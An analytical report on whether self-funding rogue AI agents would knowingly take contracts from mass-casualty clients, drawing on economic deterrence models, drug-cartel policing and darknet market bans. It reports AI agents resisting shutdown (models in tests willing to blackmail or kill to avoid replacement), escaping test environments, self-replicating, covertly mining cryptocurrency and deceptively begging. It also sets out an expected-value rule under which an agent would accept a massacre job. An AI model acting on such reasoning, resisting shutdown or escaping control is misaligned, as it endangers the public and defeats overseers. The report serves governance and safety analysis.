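# Whether profit-seeking rogue AI agents would take contracts from mass-casualty clients

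## Self-funding rogue agents and the clients in question

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, browses the web, writes and runs code, sends messages and makes payments. Most agents work for somebody who pays the bills and can switch them off. A rogue agent is one that no human or organisation controls, and it is self-funding if it earns enough to cover its computing and other costs.

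A hypothetical agent of this kind rents its own servers and covers the rent by fixing code and translating documents for strangers, who pay in cryptocurrency. The person who launched it lost interest months ago, and in a normal month it earns a few dollars more than it spends. Would it take a job from a group that was planning an attack on a crowded place, if the group explained what the work was for and offered more than the agent would otherwise earn in ten years?

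The group in this example is a mass-casualty client, meaning a buyer who wants help killing many people. Such a client could also be a single person or a government. A population is any number of rogue agents active over the same period. Some may form a lineage, meaning copies of one original with the same model and similar instructions, while others may have nothing in common except how they get their money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) uses "rogue AI" more narrowly, for AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. But an agent can also lose its controller without escaping, if its owner releases it on purpose, dies, or forgets about it.

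An agent could come to work for a mass-casualty client in three ways, and different things would prevent each. It could accept the job knowingly, meaning that it has information that the job serves mass killing and takes this into account in its reasoning, whether or not it is conscious. It could sell to anyone who pays, without asking what the work is for. Or the client could lie about the purpose. An agent's dispositions about murder affect knowing acceptance, but they don't protect against a good lie, and they may never come into play in an agent that doesn't ask. The puzzle about large fees and large risks mainly concerns knowing acceptance. However, a client who finds few knowing sellers will presumably try lying next, so a market full of agents that refuse honest offers would still not be safe.

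### How an agent could pay its own way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, worked out what it would take for an agent to support itself. Their starting point is a break-even condition. Over some period, say a week, the agent's expected revenue E[R] has to cover its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

Inference is the cost of running the language model, and retries are the money spent on failed attempts. The cost of retries is easy to underestimate, since an agent that fails at most of its jobs still pays for those attempts.

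The agent also needs somewhere to keep its money. Banks check their customers' identities and can freeze an account when a government asks. Whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it, and Marino and Juels argue that this removes the point at which authorities normally step in. They acknowledge that some control remains, since exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers, and the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze those tokens. Agents have so far been careless with money. Marino and Juels describe one that meant to tip somebody $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that an attacker tricked into handing over $100,000.

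Qu and colleagues then arrange agents on four levels. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and the agent is trivial to stop. A Level 2 agent holds its own funds and breaks even, but it still runs on one host or through one account, so whoever controls that host can stop it no matter how much money it has. A Level 3 agent can start copies of itself on other machines and pass on its keys and memory, so the lineage persists as long as new copies come online faster than anyone takes old ones down. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code when a platform changes its rules or a source of income ends.

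Self-funding starts at Level 2. Whether a self-funding agent is also rogue depends partly on who can reach the money. A developer might give every copy its own wallet, make all copies share one, or let each copy keep a private wallet and pay something like a tax on its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If the developer can empty a shared wallet, the agents are not fully out of control, and a contract with a terrorist group would be partly the developer's decision. The agent decides alone only if nobody has that kind of control. Even then, in the cases Qu and colleagues analyse, the agent would seek profit because of a human decision, since they consider only agents whose developer fixed the top-level goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue.

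Their argument about crime follows from that goal. An agent that keeps adjusting its methods to whatever brings in money may find that illegal or grey-market work pays better than honest work, and drift into it without anyone planning it. Their examples are spam, phishing and social engineering, for which people already use language models. They also imagine an agent that deals in drugs and hires humans to do the physical work. They think training in legal and ethical constraints would narrow what an agent is willing to do, but they do not trust it to hold up fully over a long deployment in which the agent has a constant financial incentive to break those constraints.

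This is quite believable for spam but less so for larger crimes, because this kind of drift depends on feedback. An agent can send thousands of phishing messages, see which wording works and do more of that. An offer to help with a massacre might come only once, and the agent would have to decide before seeing any consequences. It is therefore unlikely to drift into such work by trial and error. It would have to reason its way there or have already picked up a general indifference to law from smaller crimes. The second possibility is more worrying, and Qu and colleagues offer no evidence for or against it.

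### What agents earn now

All of this assumes that an agent can earn enough to support itself. The closest measure is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, including animations, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a paid professional's. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% for a leading agent, but that figure is already out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest results, from July 2026, as 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

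One can set these rates against the break-even condition, at least roughly. The evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project and the other two models up to $50. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project was worth $632.60 and the median project $200. Suppose that success is equally likely at every price:

| Model | Success rate | Spending cap per project | Expected income, average project | Expected income, median project |
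|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | about $100 | about $32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | about $53 | about $17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | about $40 | about $13 |

The Center for AI Safety set the caps so that most runs would finish below them, so real costs would be lower. Current models would therefore roughly break even if they can win well-paid commissions, and would probably lose money if they rely on the typical $200 job. The weaker model does better than the stronger one in this calculation only because it is cheaper to run.

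The Index excludes work with direct client contact and provides the agent with customers. A rogue agent would have to find people willing to pay an anonymous machine a professional's price, which would lower its result. It could raise its result by specialising, since Scale Labs found that the early successes clustered in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. To specialise, though, it would need to know which of its jobs came out well, and agents are poor judges of this. When the Center for AI Safety had an automated judge grade GPT-5.5's work, the judge passed 17.9% of the projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted.

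Newer models may do better. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks from the daily work of their research institute, Epoch AI. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a grading rubric, but work can earn many of the marks and still be something no client would pay for.

Outside the benchmarks, the sums are small. In *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, an AI agent that blogs as samiopenlife reported spending $2,370 and earning $50 over 79 days, though these figures are unaudited. All five of the ways it tried to earn money failed within the first 40 days. It lost access to some platforms or ran into posting limits, and it found no work on the job markets. Qu and colleagues mention another agent that reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite a model whose maker says it costs about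 a dollar an hour to run in certain configurations. At that price, a week of continuous operation costs $168, which an income of $200 would have covered. Whether an agent can support itself therefore depends on ordinary variations in price.

People have also begun to build agents that must earn money to keep running. The developer Sigil Wen launched one called Automaton in February 2026. It starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, and Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains that it may use its profits to fund a copy of itself. Wen says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." A larger experiment is iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026. newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports that it has about 80,000 active agents. Each has a computing budget, goes dormant when the budget runs out, and e-mails strangers to find paid work. One of them, Pip,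 got a $20 job and a $50 payment after a philosopher posted its e-mail online. The money seems to reflect Pip's novelty more than the value of its work.

These experiments also bear on the drift argument, but only as anecdotes. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports agents that beg for $20, warn that they will otherwise face shutdown, and sometimes pretend to be children. Users of iLands can give their agents a personality, so they may have contributed to the pretence. Marino and Juels mention an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened covert network connections and mined cryptocurrency although nobody had told it to. By contrast, OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* relays a developer's unverified claim that an agent turned to prize contests, a legal way to earn money. After the developer told it that its owner had died and that it needed nobody's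 permission, the agent opened a wallet, sent some forty sub-agents into online contests and won about $5 in 30 hours.

### Whether such populations would matter

A population of agents needs copies, and copying has become easier in one respect. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes agents that run on OpenClaw, a free framework that became hugely popular that year. A few text files of about 50 kilobytes distinguish one agent from another, and a separate company hosts the language model that does the thinking. To copy itself, an agent has to move those files and start the framework on another machine. Copying the model would involve roughly a million times as much data. The essay predicts harm on the scale of computer viruses, through scams, phishing, spam and stolen computing. It also predicts selection for the variants that spread best. Such selection favors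 whatever keeps an agent paid and running, and scruples would survive only if they interfered little with either.

The light build can, however, leave an agent dependent on a host. An agent that uses a hosted model inherits that model's refusal training, which makes it decline harmful requests, and the host can look at what the agent asks. An open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run and modify it, removes the need for a host. The essay therefore rates shutdown as anywhere from simple to very difficult. Even ordinary malware can be hard to shut down. Police forces from eight countries seized the Emotet network's servers in 2021, and within a year it was spreading again.

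People who work on AI safety have disagreed since at least 2024 about how much self-funding rogue agents matter. Sceptics argue that agents of roughly human ability would live on the fringes of society, constantly evading people trying to find them and shut them down. They would become easier to spot as they bought more computing and did more work, and once they spent large sums they would have to fool the police as well. Meanwhile they would fall behind the AI companies, which have far more computing. These sceptics worry instead about the millions of AI systems that humans deploy on purpose, some of them in very sensitive positions.

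Those who disagree concede much of this and do not expect rogue agents to rival the big companies. But they think a determined effort to eliminate the agents might fail, because computing hardware is scattered all over the world, some countries would be lax, and insurgent groups and hacker networks have outlasted well-funded attempts to destroy them. Another reply is that nobody might make the effort, since it would take cooperation among dozens of governments. It is also far from clear that any law forbids an autonomous AI from existing if it otherwise behaves. Governments might leave alone agents that ran like small businesses and caused no serious harm.

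This last reply seems the most important for the question of mass-casualty clients. If agents survive because nobody bothers to hunt them, they have a reason to refuse such clients, since taking part in a massacre is about the surest way to be hunted. But if governments pursue them relentlessly whatever they do, one more crime adds little to their danger. The sceptics' point about scale also matters less here than in the original dispute, which was largely about whether rogue agents could threaten humanity as a whole. A terrorist group needs only one competent seller, not a population of agents that rivals the AI companies.

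Events since 2024 have made the technical side of the worry more concrete. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes laboratory tests by the security group Palisade Research, in which AI agents' success rate at hacking into weakly defended computers and copying themselves there rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, finds that AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement. He writes that full escape "remain[s] hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

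There is no known population of self-funding rogue agents. The agents on iLands run on a company's platform, samiopenlife earned about 2% of what it spent, and Qu and colleagues write of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents. The rest of this report therefore concerns what such agents would do if they existed. Its evidence comes from human criminals, from companies and governments that dealt with violent clients, and from AI models that people still control.

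## How a profit-seeker would weigh a dangerous contract

The usual economic account of crime probably fits an agent that wants only money better than it fits most people. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Criminals need no special motives in this account, only different costs and benefits from other people. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

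EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the gain from the offence, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U the value the offender places on a sum of money. For an agent that values every dollar equally, U drops out and the expected gain is Y − p × f.

### The acceptance rule

Applying this to a contract with a mass-casualty client requires deciding what counts as punishment for a program. Prison would not punish it, and a fine can take only what is in its wallet, but it can also lose its future business. Suppose the agent makes a profit of π every month and has the same chance h every month of shutdown for any reason, including bankruptcy. Its expected profit is π this month, (1 − h)π next month, (1 − h)²π the month after, and so on, which adds up to π / h. This total is the agent's continuation value V, the profit it can expect from then on if it does nothing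 to raise its chance of shutdown.

The chance of punishment splits into two parts. The first, d, is the chance that somebody traces the job to the agent, perhaps because the client was a sting (police posing as a customer) or because an arrested client talked. The second, s, is the added chance that the pursuers then manage to shut the agent down, on top of the risk it ran anyway. With a fee F and costs C, the agent accepts if

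F − C > d × s × V

The following numbers are only illustrative. A client offers $2 million for a job that costs the agent $200,000, leaving a profit of $1.8 million. The agent makes $200,000 a month. With d at 0.3 and s at 0.5, the job adds a 15% chance of shutdown.

| Monthly shutdown risk | Continuation value V | Expected loss | Lowest acceptable fee | Decision at $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
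| 1% | $20 million | $3 million | $3.2 million | refuses |
| 5% | $4 million | $0.6 million | $0.8 million | accepts |
| 10% | $2 million | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | accepts |

The three agents have the same skills and are equally indifferent to murder, and differ only in how long they expect to last. The decision switches between accepting and refusing at a monthly risk of about 1.7%, or an expected lifetime of five years. Even the agent that refuses would take the contract for more than $3.2 million.

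An agent that has been shut down can't spend its fee unless copies inherit its wallet, but the rule treats the fee as safe once the client has paid it. Accounting for the chance of shutdown lowers the expected value of the $2 million fee to $1.7 million, which doesn't change any of the three decisions.

The assumption of steady profit is a more important simplification. Stigler (1974) wrote in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a professional criminal calculates the present value of expected returns and costs. An agent's returns may not last, because it has to compete with newer models that arrive every few months. If its monthly profit shrinks by 3% each month, V falls to roughly π / (h + 0.03). For the agent with a 1% shutdown risk, V is then $5 million instead of $20 million. Its expected loss falls to $750,000, so it accepts the contract.

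Agents that barely support themselves have even less to lose. One that took in $200 a week and paid $168 for computing, two of the figures in the previous section, would clear about $140 a month. Even at a monthly risk of 1%, its V is only about $14,000, and a 15% chance of losing that is worth about $2,100. Such an agent may be too incompetent to be useful to the client, but the risk to its future income would hardly deter it. If it is about to run out of money, the fee may be its only way to keep running.

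An attack could also hurt the economy that the agent sells to. Let a be the chance that the agent's help makes the difference between success and failure, and k the share of its future income that a successful attack would wipe out. The rule becomes, approximately,

F − C > V × (d × s + a × k)

With a = 0.2 and k = 0.05, the agent with a 1% shutdown risk expects to lose another $200,000 and the agent with a 10% risk another $20,000. In this example, a × k would have to reach 0.15 to matter as much as the threat of shutdown, as it would if the agent had a 50% chance of making the difference in an attack that permanently destroyed 30% of its income. Few attacks would come close. A severe pandemic might, though an agent that sells remote work could gain customers while people stayed at home. Some criminal markets ban sellers of especially dangerous goods, so the agent might also lose access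 to marketplaces, which would add to k. The formula leaves out everyone else's losses, including those of other rogue agents.

### When deletion is already the penalty

In Becker's model, a government chooses both the chance of conviction and the punishment. If offenders care only about the product of the two, the cheapest policy is to convict very few and punish them extremely harshly, because this saves money on police and courts. This policy can't work on a profit-seeking agent, because the agent loses V when it is shut down and no law can increase that loss. Becker noticed something similar about prison, where offenders who could earn more outside lose more by being locked up. An agent with poor prospects has little to lose, and a government can't make up for that with harsher punishment.

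Marginal deterrence is the discouragement that comes from punishing a worse act more heavily than a lesser one. In Stigler's example, a country executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, so someone who has already committed the assault faces no heavier punishment for murder. Similarly, if governments deleted every rogue agent they found, including those that only translate documents, an agent would face no heavier punishment for taking a dangerous contract.

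Legal scholars have made the same point about AI in general. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes AIs with unwanted goals as strategic competitors of humans, in a conflict that could turn violent. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the threat of punishment "supplies no marginal deterrence" because such AIs already expect humans to turn them off.

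This goes a little too far for self-funding agents, because V depends on how soon an agent expects to be shut down, not only on whether it does. Stigler observed that the state pursues larger crimes "more tenaciously", so the chance of capture rises along with the penalty. He took the successful hunts after Britain's Great Train Robbery and the assassination of Martin Luther King as a sign that few crimes by sane people would go undetected if the state spent enough on each. A government that already deletes every rogue agent it finds can still search much harder for one that helped with a massacre, which raises d and s even though the penalty stays the same. In the estimates that Becker cites, which cover seven felonies in US states, offences also tended to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. These are old correlations about humans, so they are only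 mildly encouraging.

A harder search reduces V less if the government was already searching hard. Suppose the government traces the job to an agent and steps up its search, permanently adding four percentage points to the agent's monthly shutdown risk. If the risk rises from 1% to 5%, V falls from $20 million to $4 million, a loss of $16 million, or 80%. If it rises from 10% to 14%, V falls from $2 million to about $1.4 million, a loss of about $0.6 million, or 29%.

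Technical obstacles may also limit how high s can be. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch can turn AI off, because strong systems run across many computers, and that researchers don't know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) goes further and argues that deterrence may make no sense against a highly capable AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing. In the rule, s would be close to zero for such a system. An agent that has to rent servers every month is more exposed, unless a friendly government gives it a safe haven where others can't enforce their laws against it. But officials may also hesitate to shut down a data centre full of other people's work to remove one agent.

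Petty crime isn't automatically the cautious choice for an agent that wants to last, because, as Stigler also observed, the risk of detection adds up over repeated offences. If each offence carries a chance p of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per scam, 36 scams carry a total risk of about 30%, the same as the single contract in the example. Stigler concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts for very large sums. He added that detection efforts grow with the size of the offence. They would grow enormously for mass killing, whereas a traced scam may lead to nothing worse than a closed account.

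### Conditional repression of drug cartels

Latin American governments have faced the same problem of marginal deterrence with drug cartels. In *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, Lessing (2014) asked why cartels attack the state, given that they don't want to overthrow it, attacks bring more soldiers, and most traffickers around the world prefer to hide.

His explanation starts from bribery. A cartel has to pay off the police, and it can either hide or fight, which here means using violence to push the price of bribes down. When political leaders order a crackdown, the police can do more damage and therefore demand larger bribes, so intimidating them becomes more worthwhile. Whether a cartel chooses to fight then depends on how much extra repression the fighting brings. If the state uses force R against a cartel that fights, a cartel that hides faces only

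R × (1 − c)

Lessing calls c the conditionality of repression. At c = 0 the state treats both cartels alike. Under conditional repression c is high, so enforcement is much harsher on offenders who cross a stated line. In his model, every state, strong or weak, has a threshold value of c below 1, and the cartel hides when c is above it. Enough force also makes the cartel hide at c = 0, but that may take more force than a state has the resources for or a democracy will permit.

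The best evidence comes from Rio de Janeiro, where for decades police raided the favelas, the city's poor informal neighbourhoods, without much regard to how the traffickers there behaved. In one study of 230 traffickers, 73.5% reported suffering police violence, while only 53% had ever been arrested. Police killed 1,330 civilians in 2007. The next year the state government began a policy called Pacification. It announced its occupations in advance, which gave traffickers time to flee or hide their guns, and the police units that stayed behind cared more about preventing violence than about stopping drug sales. When 2,700 police and soldiers entered Alemão, the stronghold of the largest cartel, in 2010, they expected a bloody battle with 500 to more than 1,000 armed men, but the operation ended within hours and three people died. By 2012 violence between cartels and the state had fallen by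 68%.

A smaller programme had tried this in a handful of favelas in 2001. Police there left alone traffickers who didn't carry guns openly, sell drugs near schools or employ children. Homicides fell to zero in the first year. In 2003 a new commander went back to the old methods, and the traffickers began confronting the police again. This was a small sample, but the same neighbourhoods changed in both directions, so an unrelated trend in the city is a less likely explanation.

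By contrast, Mexico's President Felipe Calderón sent in the army in 2006 and promised to pursue all cartels equally, with "no truce and no quarter". Violence between cartels and the state rose ninefold. In 2011, according to several of Lessing's sources, the government decided to concentrate on the Zetas, the most brazen cartel, although it publicly denied this. The Zetas seem to have responded by becoming more cautious. In 2012 their public banners became less threatening, and a captured leader described ordering his men in Veracruz to lie low.

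Lessing also studied Colombia. He told InSight Crime, which covers organised crime in the Americas, that after 1990 César Gaviria's government offered leniency to traffickers who turned themselves in, on the implicit condition that they gave up violence. He argues that this restrained even Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, until Escobar escaped from prison.

Lessing calls the evidence from Rio and Mexico "hardly dispositive". Rio also recruited new police and trained them in human rights, though he thinks the traffickers changed too abruptly for this to be the main reason. His theory does little to explain killings among cartels, which made up 88% of Mexico's drug-related homicides. *Killing in the Slums*, another study of Rio, found that whether the new kind of policing improved or worsened local security depended on the sort of criminal rule previously there. It seems reasonably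 well supported that traffickers who went on selling drugs could give up one useful kind of violence when they got something in return.

Violence returned to Rio after the government extended Pacification to larger and more difficult areas faster than it could train people and find resources. Lessing's later chapter *The Challenge of Sustaining Conditionality* (2017) adds that conditional repression usually takes more resources than treating everyone alike. It is also politically fragile, because even sporadic violence makes people ask what the leniency was for, while a government fighting an all-out war can present a massacre as proof that the cartels are desperate.

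### Whether governments could offer agents lesser pursuit

Under conditional repression, a government would give low priority to rogue agents that do ordinary business and search relentlessly for any that help mass-casualty clients. Both parts of this policy affect whether an agent accepts a dangerous job. Take the agent with a 10% monthly shutdown risk, which accepted the $2 million job. Suppose the government reduces that risk to 4% and uses the freed staff to raise d to 0.5 and s to 0.8 for the dangerous job. V rises from $2 million to $5 million, the expected loss rises from $0.3 million to $2 million, and the agent now refuses. If the government raised d and s but left the ordinary risk at 10%, the expected loss would be only $0.8 million, and the agent would still accept.

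The drawback of this policy is that it increases the number of rogue agents. An agent with a 4% monthly risk lasts 25 months on average, compared with 10 months before. If new agents keep appearing at the same rate, there will eventually be two and a half times as many, and probably more if they use the extra time and money to make copies. Some will run scams, and the policy also prolongs the lives of any agents that don't follow the acceptance rule. A government would need to be fairly confident that most agents respond to incentives before the policy seemed worthwhile.

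It would also have to decide where to draw the line. "Whatever thing you're trying to deter, you need to have a bright line," Lessing told InSight Crime. Knowingly accepting a contract for mass murder is a very bright line, but investigators would usually see only that an agent had done some work for a terrorist group. Sparing agents that the client deceived would give every agent a reason not to ask questions. Pursuing deceived agents just as hard would give agents a reason to check their clients, but it would also punish an honest mistake as heavily as deliberate help. The second policy seems better to me in theory, but checking an anonymous client may be impossible.

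Agents that have copies are harder to deter. Stigler pointed out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then gives people less protection from punishment. If a government deletes a whole lineage of copies after one of them helps with an attack, the copies that refused similar offers gained nothing by refusing. The government may still have good reasons to delete them, since they run on the same model.

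The value of the promise also depends on who makes it. Mexico's old ruling party could enforce informal rules on traffickers partly because it controlled every level of government, and this became harder once rival parties ran different police forces. An agent on rented servers faces several governments, cloud companies and payment firms, any of which might remove it for its own reasons. The agent could perhaps learn from experience if it saw that quiet agents lasted longer, but a statement from one ministry would give it little assurance. The ministry would also have to defend the policy to voters, which could be very difficult after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

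Legal rights would make the promise harder to break. In the most radical version, *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes making it a crime to delete an AI and giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up the model) and of the computing they need. The hope is that AIs with something to lose would help to suppress any that attempted a takeover. This would certainly raise V, but it would also remove the easiest way to stop an agent that turned out to be dangerous. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses this worry by proposing to settle conflicts between humans and AIs by balancing their rights under due process, as courts do when human rights conflict. Lower enforcement priority is much cheaper and easier to reverse than either proposal, but because a government can reverse it so quickly, an agent has less reason to rely on it.

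### Whether agents would follow the rule

Incentives work only on an agent that has something like preferences. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, lists this as a condition for controlling AI through incentives, along with some chance that the system is caught and some penalty if it is. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the concern that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Training them to value these things might backfire, because an agent that values its own freedom has a reason to resist shutdown.

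A rogue agent with a lasting goal of earning money may not need such training to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) explains that many formulations of a rational agent give it an incentive to preserve itself, even without a built-in instinct, because it can't achieve its objective if it is dead. The incentive weakens if the agent is uncertain about its objective and treats a human's decision to switch it off as information. That doesn't apply to a self-funding agent that is certain of its fixed profit goal and has no human in charge.

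Some experimental evidence supports this. Another LawAI commentary describes tests in which Anthropic gave 16 language models the role of an e-mail agent in a simulated company. Nearly all were willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or even murder to avoid replacement or shutdown. The threat of shutdown may influence a model that behaves like this, but such a model can hardly be trusted with an offer from a terrorist. The tests also presented an immediate threat, whereas the acceptance rule requires an agent to give up $1.8 million now for income over many years.

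Current agents are weak at planning over such a period. Qu and colleagues point out that agents build on their own earlier outputs, so a small early error can spread through everything that follows. They also note that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and operating costs together, so even an agent's developers may not know its profit well. An agent that loses track of its long-term plan, or restarts with a poor memory of it, may act as if V were small.

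Becker didn't assume perfect knowledge or fast calculation, and people who have never heard of expected utility still respond to risk. But the decision in the example is sensitive to mistakes. With a 1% monthly shutdown risk, the agent refuses as long as it puts d above 0.18, so it would accept if it believed its chance of exposure was 15% instead of 30%. There is no direct evidence of how well agents estimate such a chance. They get little practice, because an agent that learns the true risk by being caught may be shut down before it can use what it learned. The freelance tests are a bad sign, since the automated judge there overcounted acceptable work by a factor of nearly three. An agent that underestimated d by the same factor would put it at about 0.1, expect to lose $1 million, and take the job.

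## Criminal markets that banned weapons, fentanyl and hospital attacks

The people who run darknet markets, websites where anonymous sellers offer drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods, have sometimes refused products that would have earned them money. Like a rogue agent, they dealt with strangers, took payment in cryptocurrency and could lose the whole business at any time. Their refusals are some of the closest evidence on whether profit-seekers turn down dangerous work, although they usually had much less to gain from accepting it than an agent with a mass-casualty client would.

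### Why the operator bears the risk

Silk Road, which opened in February 2011, set the pattern for later markets. The site ran on Tor, a network that hides where its users and servers are. Its operators provided a shopfront for independent vendors, as eBay does. Buyers paid in bitcoin, and the operators held the money in escrow, normally releasing it to the vendor only after the buyer confirmed delivery. They also settled disputes, deducted a commission and expelled anyone who dealt outside the escrow system. In *Traveling the Silk Road*, Christin (2012) used public listings collected almost daily for about six months to estimate monthly sales at about $1.2 million and monthly commissions at about $92,000.

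This arrangement puts a lot of money and information in one place. In March 2015 the operators of another market, Evolution, disappeared with their users' bitcoin, which some vendors valued at more than $12 million (KrebsOnSecurity, 2015). Police can exploit this too. When Dutch investigators copied the servers of a market called Hansa, they obtained records of every transaction in its history and every conversation in its message system, according to WIRED's *Operation Bayonet*. A vendor who attracts the police to a market by selling guns therefore endangers thousands of drug dealers and the operator who earns a commission from them.

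A market's operator earns very little from a gun sale. In 2012 Silk Road charged 10% on the first $50 and progressively less on the rest, down to 1.5% on anything above $1,000. On a $2,500 pistol that comes to $61. If a shutdown would cost the operators a year of commissions, or about $1.1 million, the sale is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of shutdown by less than about 1 in 18,000. By the acceptance rule in the previous section, these operators should ban guns even if they think the extra risk is slight.

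A rogue agent that dealt directly with a mass-casualty client would keep the whole fee, which might equal years of its ordinary income. Market bans show, at most, that profit-seekers will give up a small gain to protect a large business. They are better evidence about an agent that runs a marketplace for other agents than about one offered such a large fee.

### Guns on Silk Road and Agora

Silk Road's guide for sellers prohibited anything whose purpose was "to harm or defraud", including assassinations, weapons, stolen credit cards and counterfeit money. Wikipedia's *Silk Road (marketplace)* also lists weapons of mass destruction among the prohibited goods. The site allowed drugs and fake driving licences. Separate websites advertise murder for hire, but they are generally scams.

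This sounds like a moral rule, and Christin noted that the operators seemed to hold crypto-anarchist ideals, roughly the belief that encryption should free people from state control. However, the operators let vendors sell guns and ammunition on Silk Road for a year, until 4 March 2012, when they moved those sales to a sister site, the Armory. The move separated guns from the profitable drug trade while the operators kept earning commission on them. The Armory closed in August, reportedly because it had too little business. Silk Road also allowed "stealth" listings, which only buyers with the right link could find. Christin didn't collect these, so his data can't show how well vendors obeyed the rules in them.

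Agora, which opened soon after Silk Road's closure in late 2013, was more permissive. It refused assassinations, poisons and weapons of mass destruction, but its vendors sold AK-47s and pistols for more than a year and a half. On 15 July 2015 it banned lethal weapons too. In an announcement reported by the technology site Motherboard, its operators complained that weapons were expensive and difficult to ship. Buyers often paid for guns that never came. The operators had no moral objection to guns, and wrote that "we wish such objects would be available for purchase".

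Stings had also become more common. In one case, Australian and American investigators arrested a gun vendor on Agora and then caught more than a dozen buyers around the world. As Motherboard explains, police who take over a vendor's account typically keep selling guns from it, and the customers provide their postal addresses. Agora's decision fits the acceptance rule well, because the trade brought in little, caused disputes and was becoming riskier. No one can tell whether the ban made Agora safer, because the market suspended trading about six weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *Dark Web's biggest marketplace Agora temporarily ceases trading due to Tor vulnerability* (2015) attributes the suspension to a weakness in Tor that might have exposed its users.

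Gun buyers could still use other markets. When Agora announced its weapons ban, Motherboard found a rival market with 83 listings for pistols, 17 for long-range rifles and 26 for explosives, though some may have been scams.

### Fentanyl, and a ban under police control

By 2018 several dark web markets had banned fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that can be up to 100 times stronger than heroin. Dealers sometimes mix the two, which makes accidental overdoses likely. *Dark web dealers voluntarily ban deadly fentanyl* (Townsend, 2018) quotes Vince O'Brien of Britain's National Crime Agency, who thought the operators had made a commercial decision. Police give weapons, explosives and fentanyl priority over milder drugs, so an operator who allows them attracts more attention. According to O'Brien, the markets that refused fentanyl were the ones that refused weapons and explosives.

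He was inferring the operators' motives from outside and said only that the risk "might well be why they do this". He also mentioned drug users who argued on forums that selling fentanyl was wrong because it killed so many people. Operators might have banned it to please such customers, whether or not they also feared the police.

Some independent evidence supports the commercial explanation. In July 2017 US authorities closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, and the Justice Department opened its announcement by calling it a major source of fentanyl and heroin linked to overdose deaths. *Fentanyl Sales in the Deep & Dark Web*, by Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal websites, quotes this announcement. It also reports that most of the online pharmacies on the ordinary web that had sold fentanyl stopped between 2016 and mid-2017, probably because of the deaths and the fear of closer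 scrutiny. Markets also had little revenue to lose by giving up fentanyl. Only 122 of AlphaBay's roughly 40,000 vendors advertised it, according to Justice Department figures in KrebsOnSecurity (2017).

Flashpoint mentions a medium-sized market that banned fentanyl in 2016, and Hansa banned it on 17 July 2017. Both bans predate the 2018 delistings, which Townsend describes as the first known case of market operators effectively banning a drug. The Hansa ban received a lot of attention. In July 2017, PYMNTS's *Dark Web Marketplace Hansa Bans Fentanyl Sales In Wake Of AlphaBay Takedown* treated it as the market's own decision and called it noble.

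The Dutch police were running Hansa at the time. German police arrested its two alleged operators on 20 June, and Dutch officers then moved the site to their own servers and impersonated the operators. Even the four moderators, who helped settle disputes, don't seem to have noticed. The police closed Hansa on 20 July, three days after the ban. Much of this account comes from the Dutch police, but they had little reason to invent their part in the ban, since they also admitted letting about 27,000 illegal transactions go through.

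Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch team, told KrebsOnSecurity that a moderator started the discussion about banning fentanyl and the police supported the proposal. Flashpoint reports that users had circulated petitions for months before the takeover, yet Hansa banned fentanyl only once the police were running it. The episode is therefore evidence that a moderator and some customers wanted a ban, but not that a criminal operator was willing to impose one. If anything, the months of unsuccessful petitions suggest that the original operators were unwilling. Their rule against firearms is better evidence of restraint, because WIRED reports that fentanyl was the only product the police banned.

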